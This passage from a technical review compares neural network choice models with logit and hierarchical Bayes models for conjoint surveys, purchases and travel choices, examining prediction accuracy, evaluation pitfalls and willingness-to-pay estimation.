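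Yin and colleagues developed the fourth method, Gradient-based Survey (GBS), themselves. It chooses each question using the answers so far and never estimates a utility function. For each feature, it keeps a probability that the best product includes that feature. If all the probabilities start at 0.5, for example, the two products in the first question differ in every feature. After each answer, the method raises the probabilities of the features in the chosen product and lowers those of the features in the rejected one. Once a feature's probability reaches 0.9, the two products differ in it only 20% of the time, so later questions concentrate on the features still in doubt.

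The number of respondents needed to find the best product was:

| True utility | Neural network | GBS |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 500 | Under 100 |
| Pairwise | 4,000 | Under 100 |
| Complex | 2,000 | Under 100 |

At ten choices per person, the network needed 5,000, 40,000 and 20,000 choices. These totals are below the about 100,000 choices at which the Moral Machine network overtook the choice models, but far above what most conjoint surveys collect. The network needed 500 people even with additive utilities, which have no interactions between attributes for a flexible model to learn.

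The logistic and HB models did best on additive utilities with few respondents, and GBS caught up at around 70. The logistic and HB models did much worse on the pairwise and complex utilities. With pairwise utilities, the product they recommended even fell in the ranking as more people answered, which Yin and colleagues attribute to bias replacing random error as the main source of error.

A rough calculation shows how large that bias was. A random product has about half of the features, so each feature appears alongside 4.5 of the other nine on average. Including it adds about 1 through its own part-worth but subtracts about 4.5 through the interactions. An additive model therefore estimates negative part-worths for almost every feature and recommends a product with none of them, and more data only narrow the uncertainty around those estimates. The best product typically has two or three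 features, and well over 100 products are better than the one with none.

Interactions this strong would be unusual in a real product, where adding a feature seldom makes most of the others worthless. Yin and colleagues also did not test a logit or HB model that included the 45 interactions, although an analyst could use one in practice and it would have matched the pairwise utilities exactly. Because every method had to recommend one product for everyone, the comparison did not test HB's main strength, which is predicting individuals.

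In another experiment, the researchers did try to design a product for each person. The population had two groups with opposite tastes, and a network turned each person's traits into part-worths. It did better than the logistic model, whose single recommendation for everyone had an average utility of zero, but GBS did better still. The network's task was unusually easy because each trait was a direct transformation of one of the person's true part-worths, which provides far more information than a survey question about age or income. The researchers did not include HB in the comparison.

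GBS needs few respondents partly because it only finds a good product. It does not rank the others or estimate part-worths, so it could not replace a conjoint model used for pricing.

### What practitioners report

Conjoint practitioners have tried neural networks, but published hit rates (accuracy when the most probable option counts as the prediction) are hard to find. Sawtooth Software (2020) wrote in the proceedings of a 2019 practitioners' conference that people had applied neural networks to estimating utilities but that HB "has generally proven more robust". Sawtooth sells HB software, and it gave no figures for this claim, which appears in a summary of a paper on another topic.

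That paper, by Kurz and Binner of bms, used networks to design the questions. In two studies, surveys designed by a network had higher hit rates than surveys from standard design software. This result doesn't show whether a network estimates utilities from the answers better than HB does. Another paper in the same proceedings, by Chrzan of Sawtooth Software and Retzer of ACT-Solutions, found that CatBoost, a machine learning method, predicted best on ten datasets. But CatBoost uses decision trees rather than a neural network, and the main statistical alternative was a form of multinomial logit, not HB.

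There is some evidence that flexible utilities can help. In 2016, a semi-compensatory choice model, which can let one unacceptable feature rule out an option, won Sawtooth Software's prize competition for conjoint models, though it was not a neural network.

Practitioners now use machine learning alongside HB. Sawtooth Software's *Proceedings of the Sawtooth Research Conference* (2025) describe a project at the consumer goods company P&G that combined 73 surveys in which 44,000 people picked the best and worst advertising claims. An HB model put all the results on one scale. A machine learning model then used each claim's wording to predict how well it would do, so that the company could assess new claims before testing them. No paper listed in the proceedings tests a neural network against HB for estimating part-worths.

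### A direct comparison on yogurt purchases

Liu and Zhang compared a network with HB on purchases instead of survey answers. Their data record 98 shoppers' repeated choices among four yogurt brands. The models received each brand's name, its price and whether a newspaper advertisement featured it. Liu and Zhang held out each shopper's last three purchases, 294 in total.

Their network, TabPFN, works differently from those described so far. Its developers trained it once, on millions of artificial datasets, to make predictions from a table of examples. To predict yogurt purchases, the analyst gives it the earlier purchases as part of its input, and its weights do not change. Liu and Zhang tried it with and without a column identifying the shopper.

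| Model | Hit rate | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled logit | 0.476 | 1.153 |
| Pooled network | 0.483 | 1.115 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.745 | 0.725 |
| Network with shopper's identity | 0.762 | 0.671 |
| The same, plus price rank | 0.772 | 0.648 |
| Network with identity, comparing brands in pairs | 0.748 | 0.807 |

Replacing the pooled logit with a pooled network raised the hit rate by less than one point, while switching to hierarchical Bayes (HB) raised it by 27 points. Identifying the respondent therefore mattered far more than using a flexible function. A network that was also given the respondent's identity slightly outperformed HB and took 4.4 seconds instead of 70.4.

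The lead is small, however. The difference between 0.745 and 0.772 is eight purchases out of 294. Liu and Zhang also picked the best of 37 versions of the network using the same purchases on which they report its results. Five shoppers account for about 91% of the difference in log loss, and the median difference in hit rate is zero. The best version also uses each brand's price rank among the four, so a brand's score depends on its rivals' prices and is not a fixed utility. The version that compared brands in pairs, which is closest to a paired conjoint survey, had about the same hit rate as HB but a worse log loss.

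The result also depended on how often people had bought yogurt:

| Purchases per shopper | Shoppers | HB hit rate | Network hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 31 | 0.624 | 0.570 |
| 11–20 | 33 | 0.687 | 0.798 |
| 21–40 | 21 | 0.889 | 0.937 |
| Over 40 | 13 | 0.949 | 0.923 |

With each shopper's last three purchases held out, the models had 8 to 17 earlier choices per shopper in the 11–20 group, about as many as in a conjoint survey. The network had its largest lead there, correctly predicting 79 of the 99 held-out purchases compared with 68 for HB. When there were fewer choices per shopper, it was more useful that HB pulls each shopper's estimates towards the population. Liu and Zhang partly made up for this by training an older version of the network further on all the shoppers' purchases, which raised its hit rate in the 5–10 group from 0.527 to 0.645, just above HB's.

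It is unclear whether the lead would carry over to a survey. The yogurt shoppers chose among the same four brands every time, so a model could predict many purchases just by learning each person's usual brand. A conjoint survey keeps changing the combinations of features, so there is no usual choice to learn, and the model has to use the same dozen answers to estimate how much the person values each feature.

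## Do neural models also win on shopping and travel choices?

Data on purchases and journeys usually involve more than two options. The yogurt shoppers, for example, chose among four brands. The logit model gives option $i$ the probability $e^{V_i}/\sum_j e^{V_j}$, where the sum covers every option. A twin network uses the same formula but replaces $V_i$ with its own score $v(x_i)$, computed with the same weights for every option.

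Scores depend heavily on the number of options. A random guess among three travel modes is right 33% of the time and has a log loss of 1.10. Among 30 hotels, it is right 3% of the time and has a log loss of 3.40.

Neural networks usually predict shopping and travel choices more accurately than a plain logit, often by three to five percentage points. But other flexible models do as well as networks or better, and the networks' lead has shrunk to about one point against a logit with the same inputs.

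### Simulated shoppers and real travellers

West, Brockett and Golden (1997) assigned decision rules to simulated consumers. Some accepted a product only if every attribute passed a minimum, some wanted every attribute to lie between a lower and an upper limit, and some added the attributes up. A neural network outperformed logistic regression on the non-linear rules and did no worse on the additive one. It also did better on real data about which shops people used.

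Wang, Mo and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models*, collected 35 similar comparisons from transport research. A neural network came first in 16, and a method that combines many simpler models came first in 11. But many of these studies compared a network only with a logit, so no other method could have come first in them.

They then ran a much larger comparison of their own, with 105 methods from 12 families. The data came from a US household survey, trip records from London and a designed choice survey from Singapore. Most tests involved predicting how people travel, but some used the US data to predict trip purpose and car ownership. Each of the 1,394 experiment points was one method trained on one dataset, at one sample size, to predict one outcome.

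Neural networks had the highest average accuracy, 57.8%. Random forests, which average many decision trees, reached 57.1%, and boosting, which adds models one at a time to correct earlier errors, reached 57.0%. The discrete choice models averaged 54.4% and ranked seventh among the 12 model families.

The networks' lead depended on the amount of data. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

| Method | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
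|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logit | 52.7 | 55.2 | 55.8 |
| Best logistic regression | 57.5 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
| Network with five layers of 200 units | 51.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| Best network | 57.2 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
| Gradient boosting | 58.7 | 62.1 | 63.5 |

With 1,000 cases, the five-layer network did worse than the standard logit, and the best network had only one hidden layer. The five-layer network was four points ahead of the logit with 10,000 cases and seven points ahead with 100,000. The largest samples leave out Singapore, which had too few answers, so comparing models at the same sample size is safer than comparing results across sizes.

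The logistic regressions are also linear models, yet they came within 0.3 points of the best network at every sample size, so most of the networks' lead over the standard logit in this benchmark was not due to hidden layers. Wang, Mo and colleagues suggest two reasons why the standard logit did worse. Analysts tend to leave inputs out of a choice model so that they can estimate it, and the software used for the choice models made it hard to penalise large weights. The second reason is unlikely to be the main one, because penalties matter less as samples grow, while the gap between the logistic regressions and the standard logit was widest at 100,000 cases.

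London shows the same pattern. The standard logit scored 69.2%, the best logistic regression 73.5% and the best network 73.9%. Singapore, the closest of the three to a conjoint survey, is a partial exception. There, the standard logit scored 52.6%, no logistic regression scored above 54.7%, and the best network reached 55.6%.

### Hotel bookings

Aouad and Désir (2022), in *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks*, designed a network called RUMnet for choices among many products. Unlike an ordinary twin network, RUMnet also allows for things that the data leave out. A set of $K$ small networks turns each option's recorded attributes into $K$ possible versions of its unrecorded ones, and another $K$ networks do the same for the customer. A final network scores the option from all of this together. The prediction is the average over every combination:

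$$P(i) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\frac{e^{v_{i,kl}}}{\sum_j e^{v_{j,kl}}}$$

With $K = 5$, for example, the model averages 25 sets of logit probabilities. Aouad and Désir prove that a RUMnet can come as close as desired to any model in which people pick the option with the highest random utility, and that every RUMnet is itself such a model. A RUMnet therefore can't represent some context effects, such as when adding a hotel to the list makes people more likely to book one of the others.

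Zhang, Ren and Li (2026), in *Logic-Logit*, tried to get similar flexibility without a network. Their utility function is a weighted sum of rules, each requiring several conditions to hold at once, such as "the house costs less than $500,000 and is within five miles of a good school." Each rule is an interaction column in a logit model, but an algorithm searches for the columns. It starts with no rules and calculates how quickly the loss would fall if a candidate rule's weight moved away from zero. It then adds the most promising candidates, refits all the weights and drops the rules that contribute little. An outer loop repeats the search to find more types of customer, each with its own rules.

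In a simulation with three types of customer who followed nine rules in total, the method recovered eight rules exactly. Its test log loss was 2.58, compared with 2.57 for RUMnet and 2.77 for a mixed logit, which sorts customers into types with different part-worths but has no interactions. As in the simulations by West and co-authors, flexible models predicted clearly better when the true rule was non-linear.

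Real bookings gave a less tidy result. Zhang, Ren and Li used searches on Expedia, first with 10,000 for training and 28 to 32 hotels per search, then with 50,000 and 15 to 32 hotels. The table gives the test scores, using the version of Logic-Logit with the lowest test loss:

| Model | Log loss, 10,000 searches | Accuracy | Log loss, 50,000 searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logit | 3.142 | 16.0% | 2.958 | 16.1% |
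| Mixed logit | 2.958 | 16.6% | 2.834 | 18.8% |
| Plain network | 3.167 | 21.2% | 3.270 | 8.6% |
| RUMnet | 3.074 | 14.9% | 2.753 | 20.7% |
| Logic-Logit | 2.968 | 17.4% | 2.817 | 19.9% |

The shorter lists make the second task easier, so the two log loss columns are not comparable. On the smaller sample, the mixed logit had a slightly lower loss than Logic-Logit, which Zhang, Ren and Li describe as the best model there, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. Both models beat RUMnet on that sample. With 50,000 searches, RUMnet was the best model in the table. It gave the hotel the customer booked about 8% more probability than the mixed logit did, on a geometric average.

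This is the strongest result for neural utilities in the recent studies, because the mixed logit is a reasonable baseline. A simpler network that gave every customer the same utility function also beat the mixed logit, with a log loss of 2.783. On the yogurt data, knowing which customer was choosing mattered far more than flexible utilities. The hotel models had no purchase history to learn from, which may be why flexible utilities mattered more there.

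The plain network takes all the hotels as a single input, like the concatenation network for pairs, so it has to learn separately what counts as a good price at each position in the list. It did badly on the larger sample even though it had five times as much data.

Much of what these models learned concerns how the website presents hotels. In the Logic-Logit results, 85% of the mixture is a customer type that responds mainly to a hotel's position on the page. The sample included only searches in which Expedia had ordered the hotels by its own recommendations. A high position may therefore attract bookings both because people look there first and because Expedia puts better hotels there. A conjoint survey could separate these effects by showing the hotels in random order.

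### Travel choices with a matched logit

*Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (August 2026) uses a fairer baseline. The paper is mainly about policy simulation. Its model learns how travellers' traits depend on each other, so that a planner who simulates a rise in income can let car ownership rise too. To test the model's predictions, the researchers compared it with a plain network and with a logit that had the same inputs, including some interactions between traits chosen in advance.

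They used two datasets. In a Seoul survey, 863 commuters each answered six questions about taking a bus, the subway or an on-demand shuttle, and the researchers had a formal design for varying the waiting times, fares and other attributes. The London data cover 81,086 trips by foot, bicycle, public transport or car. The scores are averages over five test sets:

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Log loss |
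|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Matched logit | 58.3% | 0.916 |
| Seoul | Neural-Bayesian model | 58.4% | 0.916 |
| Seoul | Plain network | 59.3% | 0.898 |
| London | Matched logit | 74.0% | 0.681 |
| London | Neural-Bayesian model | 74.2% | 0.675 |
| London | Plain network | 74.6% | 0.659 |

The plain network won narrowly on both datasets. In Seoul, it typically gave the option the commuter chose a probability of 0.407, against 0.400 for the logit. Its accuracy lead of one point is smaller than the variation between test sets, which had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. But if all the models used the same test sets, the difference between them could vary less than that.

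Wang, Mo and colleagues used the same London trips. In their benchmark, the best network beat the standard logit by 4.7 points, whereas here the lead over the matched logit is 0.6 points. The logit's better specification may not explain the whole change, because the two studies prepared the data differently and the 2021 scores average over smaller samples. Still, the 4.7-point lead is probably not a good measure of how much hidden layers add.

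The Seoul survey is close to a conjoint study in size and design, so the one-point gap is a useful guide. But the gap is between pooled models, and neither uses hierarchical Bayes.

### Curves without a network

The matched logit still assumed straight-line effects for most travel attributes, so each extra minute of waiting reduced a given traveller's utility by the same amount. Salvadé and Hillel (November 2026) tested the effect of changing only this assumption, replacing the straight lines for time and cost with curves built from many small decision trees. They tried four kinds of curve in each of nine kinds of choice model, making 36 comparisons.

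Most of the tests used Swissmetro, a survey with 9,036 choices between train, car and a proposed high-speed underground line. The curves had a lower test log loss than the straight lines in 35 of the 36 comparisons. These are some of the results:

| Choice model | Straight lines | Best curves | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logit | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.021 |
| Latent class (two groups with different tastes) | 0.811 | 0.788 | 0.023 |
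| Logit that includes the previous choice | 0.745 | 0.722 | 0.023 |
| Binary probit (train or car only) | 0.468 | 0.361 | 0.107 |
| Model with a latent attitude to cars | 0.559 | 0.482 | 0.077 |

The one failure was a latent class model whose training was numerically unstable. The score of 35 out of 36 is less conclusive than it sounds, because 32 of the comparisons used versions of the same survey and each dataset had only one training-test split. The gain for the attitude model is based on about 270 test choices.

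The large gain for the probit model probably comes from very long or expensive trips. Salvadé and Hillel found that straight lines imply enormous penalties for these trips, so the predicted probability of taking one is tiny, and log loss is very high when someone does. The predicted probability is even smaller in a probit model because the normal curve falls away faster than the logistic curve.

The curves are the only change to the standard logit, which still has no interactions between time and cost and no neural network. Yet the gain of 0.021 is about as large as the plain network's gains over the matched logit in Seoul (0.018) and London (0.022). The datasets differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, and Salvadé and Hillel did not test a network on Swissmetro. Still, their result shows that non-linearity alone can produce a gain of this size, so when a network beats a straight-line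 model, the reason may be curves that a simpler method could also learn.

The 2021 benchmark had a similar result. The most accurate of its 105 methods was LogitBoost, a boosting method that used trees with a single split. Each tree uses only one input, so their sum can represent a nonlinear effect of an input but not an interaction between inputs. LogitBoost's lead may be partly due to a quirk of the software, since on trip purpose it was seven points ahead of the second-best method, while the next nine were within 1.5 points of each other. Gradient boosting, a more conventional method, came second overall and also beat the networks on average.

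This makes the travel results less encouraging for conjoint analysis than they look. When each price has its own part-worth, the main-effects logit can already fit a curve, so a network would have to improve on it in some other way. The travel results apply more directly when the analyst enters price as a plain number.

### How comparisons go wrong

These studies differ in how well they guard against three common faults:

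| Study | Are a person's choices kept on one side of the split? | Linear baseline | Log loss reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Mo and colleagues | No, except for car ownership, where each household counts once | Choice models without penalties, plus penalised logistic regressions | No |
| Zhang, Ren and Li | Split by date of search, not by customer | Straight-line logit and mixed logit | Yes |
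| Neural-Bayesian model | Yes in the main split, by respondent or household | Logit with the same inputs and chosen interactions | Yes |
| Salvadé and Hillel | Yes | Mostly simple models of time and cost | Yes, but no accuracy |

A flexible model can score well on repeated choices by recognising the people who made them. Suppose half of all commuters take the car 90% of the time and the other half take it 10% of the time, whatever the fares. Each commuter answers several questions, and four of those answers are in the training data. A flexible model that can recognise people from their age, income and address could predict each person's remaining answers from the majority of those four, and it would be right 88% of the time. On new commuters, it would be right 50% of the time if those traits don't predict who prefers the car. A pooled additive model would score about 50% in both cases because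 it can't recognise individuals.

On Swissmetro, adding a person's previous choice to the straight-line logit lowered its log loss by 0.067, about three times as much as the curves did. This was not leakage, because Salvadé and Hillel kept all of a person's answers on the same side of the split. But the gain gives some idea of how much information could leak if a split put one person's answers in both the training and test data.

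In the 2021 benchmark, the same person's answers are more likely to appear in both the training and test data as the sample grows. The Singapore survey has 11,613 answers from 2,003 people. If answers are spread evenly across people, about 30% of the test answers in a random sample of 1,000 have another answer by the same person in the training data. In a sample of 10,000, the figure is over 99%. Some of the networks' improvement with more data may therefore come from matching test answers to respondents in the training data.

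Testing a model on people whose choices were in its training data is reasonable if the aim is to predict their later choices, but the fair comparison is then with hierarchical Bayes rather than a pooled logit.

In the larger hotel test, some runs of the standard logit probably stopped too early, making it a weak baseline. Its training loss had a standard deviation of 0.134 across runs, compared with 0.001 to 0.032 for the other models. A logit can't get stuck in a local minimum, so repeated runs on similar data should reach nearly the same loss. RUMnet's lead over this logit is 0.205, two and a half times its lead over the mixed logit.

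Long computing times weakened the baselines in the 2021 benchmark. A mixed logit took more than ten hours to train on 10,000 cases, so Wang, Mo and colleagues trained it only on samples of 1,000. They also let only each option's constant vary across people and kept sensitivity to time and cost the same for everyone.

Networks can be weak baselines too. Zhang, Ren and Li also predicted which of 14 treatments doctors gave to patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Five kinds of network trained on 3,000 records were right 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing and 26% for Logic-Logit. Because the networks barely beat guessing, their results are weak evidence of what a well-trained network could do.

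On the smaller hotel sample, the plain network picked the right hotel more often than any other model, 21.2% of the time, but it had the worst log loss, meaning its probabilities were poor overall. It might suit a company that only wants to show each customer one hotel, but a company that adds up probabilities to forecast bookings would do better with the mixed logit, despite its lower accuracy.

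Wang, Mo and colleagues had a practical reason for reporting only accuracy, since some of their 105 methods don't produce probabilities. But their networks and logit models do, and reporting log loss for those would have shown whether the networks, which predicted more choices correctly, also gave better probabilities.

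## Can a neural model still give part-worths and willingness to pay?

A carmaker that runs a conjoint study usually wants to know how much an automatic gearbox matters to buyers, how much more it can charge for one, and how many people would buy a car that doesn't exist yet. Predicting choices is rarely the main purpose of such studies.

A twin network can answer these questions in principle, because it gives every car a utility. Partial dependence gives the counterpart to a part-worth, and the utilities of a new car and its rivals can be used to forecast their shares. Answering the pricing question requires willingness to pay, the price change that exactly offsets a change in another attribute. Unrestricted networks have had the most trouble with willingness to pay.

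### A ratio of slopes

Suppose an additive model gives electric cars the utility

$$V = 0.8\,x_{\text{auto}} + 0.01\,r - 0.1\,p$$

where $r$ is the range in kilometres and $p$ the price in thousands of pounds. An automatic gearbox adds 0.8, and every extra £1,000 subtracts 0.1, so willingness to pay for the automatic is £8,000.

For an attribute that varies continuously, let the range rise by a small amount $dr$ and the price by $dp$. Utility stays the same if

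$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial r}\,dr + \frac{\partial V}{\partial p}\,dp = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dp}{dr} = -\frac{\partial V/\partial r}{\partial V/\partial p}$$

Here the ratio is 0.01/0.1, or £100 per kilometre, for any car at any price. The scale of the noise cancels out of the ratio, so willingness to pay is safer to compare between groups than part-worths are.

The formula also works for a network, with $v$ in place of $V$, but the slopes now depend on the car. Suppose a network has learned that range stops mattering above 400 km and that buyers are twice as sensitive to price above £30,000:

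$$v = 0.8\,x_{\text{auto}} + 0.01\,\big[r - \text{ReLU}(r-400)\big] - 0.1\,p - 0.1\,\text{ReLU}(p-30)$$

For a car with a 300 km range and a price of £35,000, the slopes of utility are 0.01 per kilometre and −0.2 per £1,000, so an extra kilometre is worth £50. If the car cost £25,000, the extra kilometre would be worth £100, and in a car with a 450 km range it would be worth nothing.

Gearbox type is a category, so the score has no slope with respect to it. The analyst has to search for the price rise that brings the score back to where it started after a switch from manual to automatic. For a £25,000 manual, the switch adds 0.8 to the score. The first £5,000 of the price rise lowers the score by 0.5, and another £1,500 lowers it by the remaining 0.3, so willingness to pay is £6,500. Dividing 0.8 by the price slope at £25,000 would give £8,000, which is too high because the slope gets steeper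 above £30,000.

The chain rule gives the exact slope of a trained network almost anywhere. Salvadé and Hillel are therefore too pessimistic about networks when they argue that, without an explicit formula for the utility function, an analyst can only approximate slopes at the data points. It is harder to tell whether the survey answers support the exact slope.

### Unstable slopes and wrong signs

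An early attempt to extract these quantities shows how unreliable they can be. Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, used a Singapore survey in which people chose between walking, public transport, ride-hailing, driving and a self-driving car. They selected a network with five hidden layers and trained it 100 times with the same data and settings.

Three of these runs predicted 58.6%, 59.5% and 60.2% of the test choices correctly, but they differed in their estimates of how people respond to the cost of driving. In one, the probability of driving fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from $7 to $9. In another, the probability started to rise above $25, where there were few observations.

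Willingness to pay is even less stable, because it divides one uncertain slope by another. Suppose two buyers value an automatic at 0.8, but the network estimates a price slope of −0.2 per £1,000 for one and −0.01 for the other. Their willingness to pay is then £4,000 and £80,000, an average of £42,000. A small error that turned the second slope positive would make that buyer's willingness to pay negative.

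Wang and colleagues used neural networks to estimate the value of time, which is willingness to pay for an hour less travel. In one trained network, the median was a plausible $27 an hour, but a sizeable share of people had negative values. The estimates also varied widely between training runs, and some were negative.

Averaging the 100 networks helped. The average probability of driving fell most steeply between about $5 and $20, as expected, and the predicted share of driving was 46.9%, close to the actual 44.5%. The logit model predicted 68.6%, but this comparison looks unfair because a logit with a constant for each travel mode exactly reproduces the shares in its training data, so it shouldn't be 24 points off on similar test data. Perhaps the researchers counted each person's most probable mode instead of adding up the probabilities.

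Averaging did not remove every implausible prediction. Once driving cost more than $20, the averaged networks predicted that raising its cost further would make people less likely to take public transport. This could happen because the network takes all five modes as one input, so the cost of driving can directly lower the utility of a bus. In a twin network, any change that makes one option less likely makes all the others more likely.

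Since then, researchers have mostly tried to restrict the network in advance. Salvadé and Hillel list many such models in their November 2026 paper, including networks whose utility can only fall as price or travel time rises.

### Why adding a linear part is not enough

An obvious remedy is to keep the part-worths $w_k$ and let a network $g$ add whatever they miss, as Zhang and colleagues did in ConjointNet's residual design. But the choices cannot determine these weights. For any numbers $c_k$,

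$$v(x) = \sum_k w_k x_k + g(x) = \sum_k (w_k + c_k)\,x_k + \Big[g(x) - \sum_k c_k x_k\Big]$$

The term in square brackets is just another function that a network can learn. For a column of zeros and ones, one extra hidden unit is enough, because ReLU($x$) equals $x$. Any amount can therefore move from the linear part to the network without changing a single prediction. Here are three versions of the same model, all with a price weight of −0.1:

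| Automatic's weight in the linear part | Automatic's effect in the network | Total | Willingness to pay, using only the linear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | £8,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | £2,000 |
| −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −£4,000 |

More respondents would not help, because the three versions fit any set of answers equally well. Training will still produce one of them, but which one depends on the starting weights, the penalties and when the analyst stops it.

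The total effect does not have this problem, so an analyst can calculate willingness to pay from $v$ and ignore the $w_k$. The analyst can also fix the split by convention, for example by requiring that changing an attribute leaves $g$ unchanged on average over the survey's cars. The weight $w_k$ is then the attribute's average effect.

*Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* shows how large the errors can be. The researchers simulated choices between two options with the utility

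$$V = -p + 0.5a + 0.5b + qc$$

where the product $qc$ is an interaction that the analyst doesn't know about. They trained each model on 1,000 choices, tested it on 200, and repeated this 100 times. The errors in the table are average percentage errors, and the last column is the kind of ratio that gives willingness to pay:

| Model | Test log loss | Error in weight of $p$ | Error in weight of $a$ | Error in their ratio |
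|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the correct interaction | 0.47 | 6% | 14% | 11% |
| Logit without the interaction | 0.62 | 27% | 27% | 16% |
| Linear part plus network, same inputs | 0.54 | 60% | 74% | 460% |
| Linear part plus network, separate inputs | 0.49 | 7% | 15% | 11% |

A model that predicts choices worse can give a better estimate of willingness to pay. The model with shared inputs predicted better than the logit without the interaction, but its willingness-to-pay ratio was useless. The logit's ratio was fairly accurate even though its weights were off by 27%, because the missing interaction acts much like extra noise. It shrinks all the weights by a similar factor, which cancels in the ratio.

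### Separate inputs: L-MNL

The last row of the table is the paper's own model, the Learning Multinomial Logit or L-MNL. It divides the inputs into two groups:

$$V_i = \sum_k \beta_k x_{ik} + r_i(q)$$

The attributes $x$ enter only the linear part, and the other inputs $q$ enter only the network $r$. Since $r$ never receives the price, it cannot take over any of the price's effect. Willingness to pay is the ratio of two $\beta$ weights, as in an ordinary logit.

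This works only if the network cannot infer $x$ from $q$. In the simulations, the weights were about as accurate as the true model's when the correlation between one input from each group and the other was 0.4 or less. They remained more accurate than the logit's up to a correlation of 0.8. A conjoint survey has an advantage here because its attributes can vary independently.

However, the restriction rules out some interactions. Han and colleagues point out that inputs to the network can make an option more or less attractive overall but cannot change how much people care about time or cost. If income goes into the network, for example, the model cannot represent richer people as less sensitive to price. In a twin model for pairs of cars, the output of a network given only the respondent's traits would cancel out, so the analyst would have to include some car attributes, such as brand and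 body type, and accept that these cannot interact with price.

In the simulation, separating the inputs improved the fit because the restriction was correct. The researchers also tested L-MNL on the Swissmetro travel survey. Its test log loss was 0.615 with time, cost and service frequency in the linear part and everything else in the network. The log loss was 0.734 for a logit with the same inputs and 0.795 for the researchers' original logit, which used fewer inputs.

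Adding the network lowered the estimated value of time by almost half, from about 116 Swiss francs an hour for the original logit to about 64 for L-MNL. These figures come from dividing the time weight by the cost weight. The paper's table seems to show the value of time rising, from 0.52 to 0.94, because it reports the inverse ratio, which is in minutes per franc.

The reported gain in fit may also be overstated. Each Swissmetro respondent answered nine questions, but neither the 7,234 training choices nor the 1,802 test choices are divisible by nine, so at least one person's answers must have been divided between the two sets. If the split was random, most people's were. The network's inputs included each person's age, income, origin and destination, which could be enough to identify many respondents and let the network use their training choices to predict their test choices.

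Results from a smaller Swiss survey, with 1,089 training choices, are more useful to conjoint analysts. L-MNL predicted better than the logit when its linear part kept all the terms an expert had chosen. When the researchers moved most of these terms into the network, the model overfitted and predicted poorly.

### A network that sets each person's weights: TasteNet

TasteNet, by Han and colleagues, uses the network to produce weights instead of utilities. The network receives a person's traits $z_n$ and outputs a weight for each attribute. The simplest version is

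$$V_{in} = \sum_k \beta_k(z_n)\,x_{ik}$$

An analyst can also keep some weights the same for everyone. Suppose the price weight is −0.1 per £1,000 for all buyers, and the network gives an automatic a weight of 1.2 for a 60-year-old and 0.4 for a 25-year-old. They would then pay £12,000 and £4,000 for an automatic. These amounts vary with the buyer but don't depend on the car's other attributes, because the utility is still additive in the attributes. TasteNet could not learn that sports suspension is worth less in a car with a third row of seats unless the analyst added that interaction.

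TasteNet can also enforce the sign of a weight. If $b$ is the network's raw output, the weight on travel time or price can be $-\text{ReLU}(-b)$ or $-e^{-b}$, neither of which is ever positive. The exponential is safer for price because the ReLU version can be exactly zero, which would make willingness to pay infinite.

Han and colleagues tested this on 14,000 simulated choices between two trips. The value of time depended on income, full-time work, flexible hours and interactions between these traits. They fixed the cost weight at −1, so the time weight gave the value of time directly.

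| Model | Test log loss | Test accuracy | Average error in value of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without interactions between traits | 0.546 | 72.2% | $1.70 an hour |
| TasteNet | 0.466 | 78.6% | $0.06 an hour |
| Logit with the correct interactions | 0.460 | 78.5% | $0.08 an hour |

TasteNet's log loss was only 0.006 higher than that of a logit with the correct formula. When the researchers applied the models to new people with evenly spread incomes, TasteNet's average error rose to $0.28 an hour, against $2.27 for the logit without interactions. These results are nearly as good as possible, but the simulated people had additive utilities, as TasteNet assumes, and 10,000 training choices is more than most conjoint surveys collect.

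On Swissmetro, TasteNet also predicted better and gave higher average values of time than the logit models in the study. On the same survey, L-MNL gave a lower value of time than its logit baseline, once its inverted ratio is corrected. The two papers used different logit baselines, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show how much the estimated value of time can depend on where the analyst puts the network.

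### The same price curve for every option: ASS-NN

Hernández, Mouter and van Cranenburgh (2024), in *An economically-consistent discrete choice model with flexible utility specification*, start from a different requirement, that "one euro is one euro". If each travel mode has its own network, a euro spent on the train can reduce utility more than a euro spent on the car, and adding up willingness to pay across modes no longer makes sense. Their model, ASS-NN, gives option $j$ the utility

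$$V_j = f_j(x_j) + g(c_j)$$

where $c_j$ is the cost and $x_j$ the other attributes. Each option has its own network $f_j$, but all of them share the cost network $g$. The value of a minute saved on option $j$ is the slope of $f_j$ with respect to time divided by the slope of $g$. A minute on a crowded train can be worth more than a minute in a car, but at any given cost, an extra euro counts the same for both.

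A twin network applies the same function to every car, but its price slope can still depend on the car's other attributes, so an extra £1,000 might matter more for an automatic than for a manual at the same price. Putting price in a separate network $g$ prevents this, but it also stops the model from learning that people react differently to the price of a luxury brand.

The functions $f_j$ and $g$ share no inputs, so the split between them is fixed up to a constant, but the formula doesn't force $g$ to fall as cost rises. Hernández and colleagues reduce the risk of an odd curve by training the model 100 times and averaging the predictions. In simulations, the model recovered the true utility function and willingness to pay. On Swissmetro, it fitted the choices better than logit models with several different utility formulas, so its extra flexibility improved the fit more than its restrictions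 reduced it.

### Fixing the logit weights first: DeepLogit

Oon, Mepparambath and Feng (2025), in *DeepLogit*, found that weights from models such as L-MNL and TasteNet were unstable on their data, possibly because of the training settings. They therefore work in two steps. They first fit an ordinary logit, then hold its weights $\hat\beta_k$ fixed and train a larger model around them:

$$V_i = \sum_k \hat\beta_k x_{ik} + h(q_i)$$

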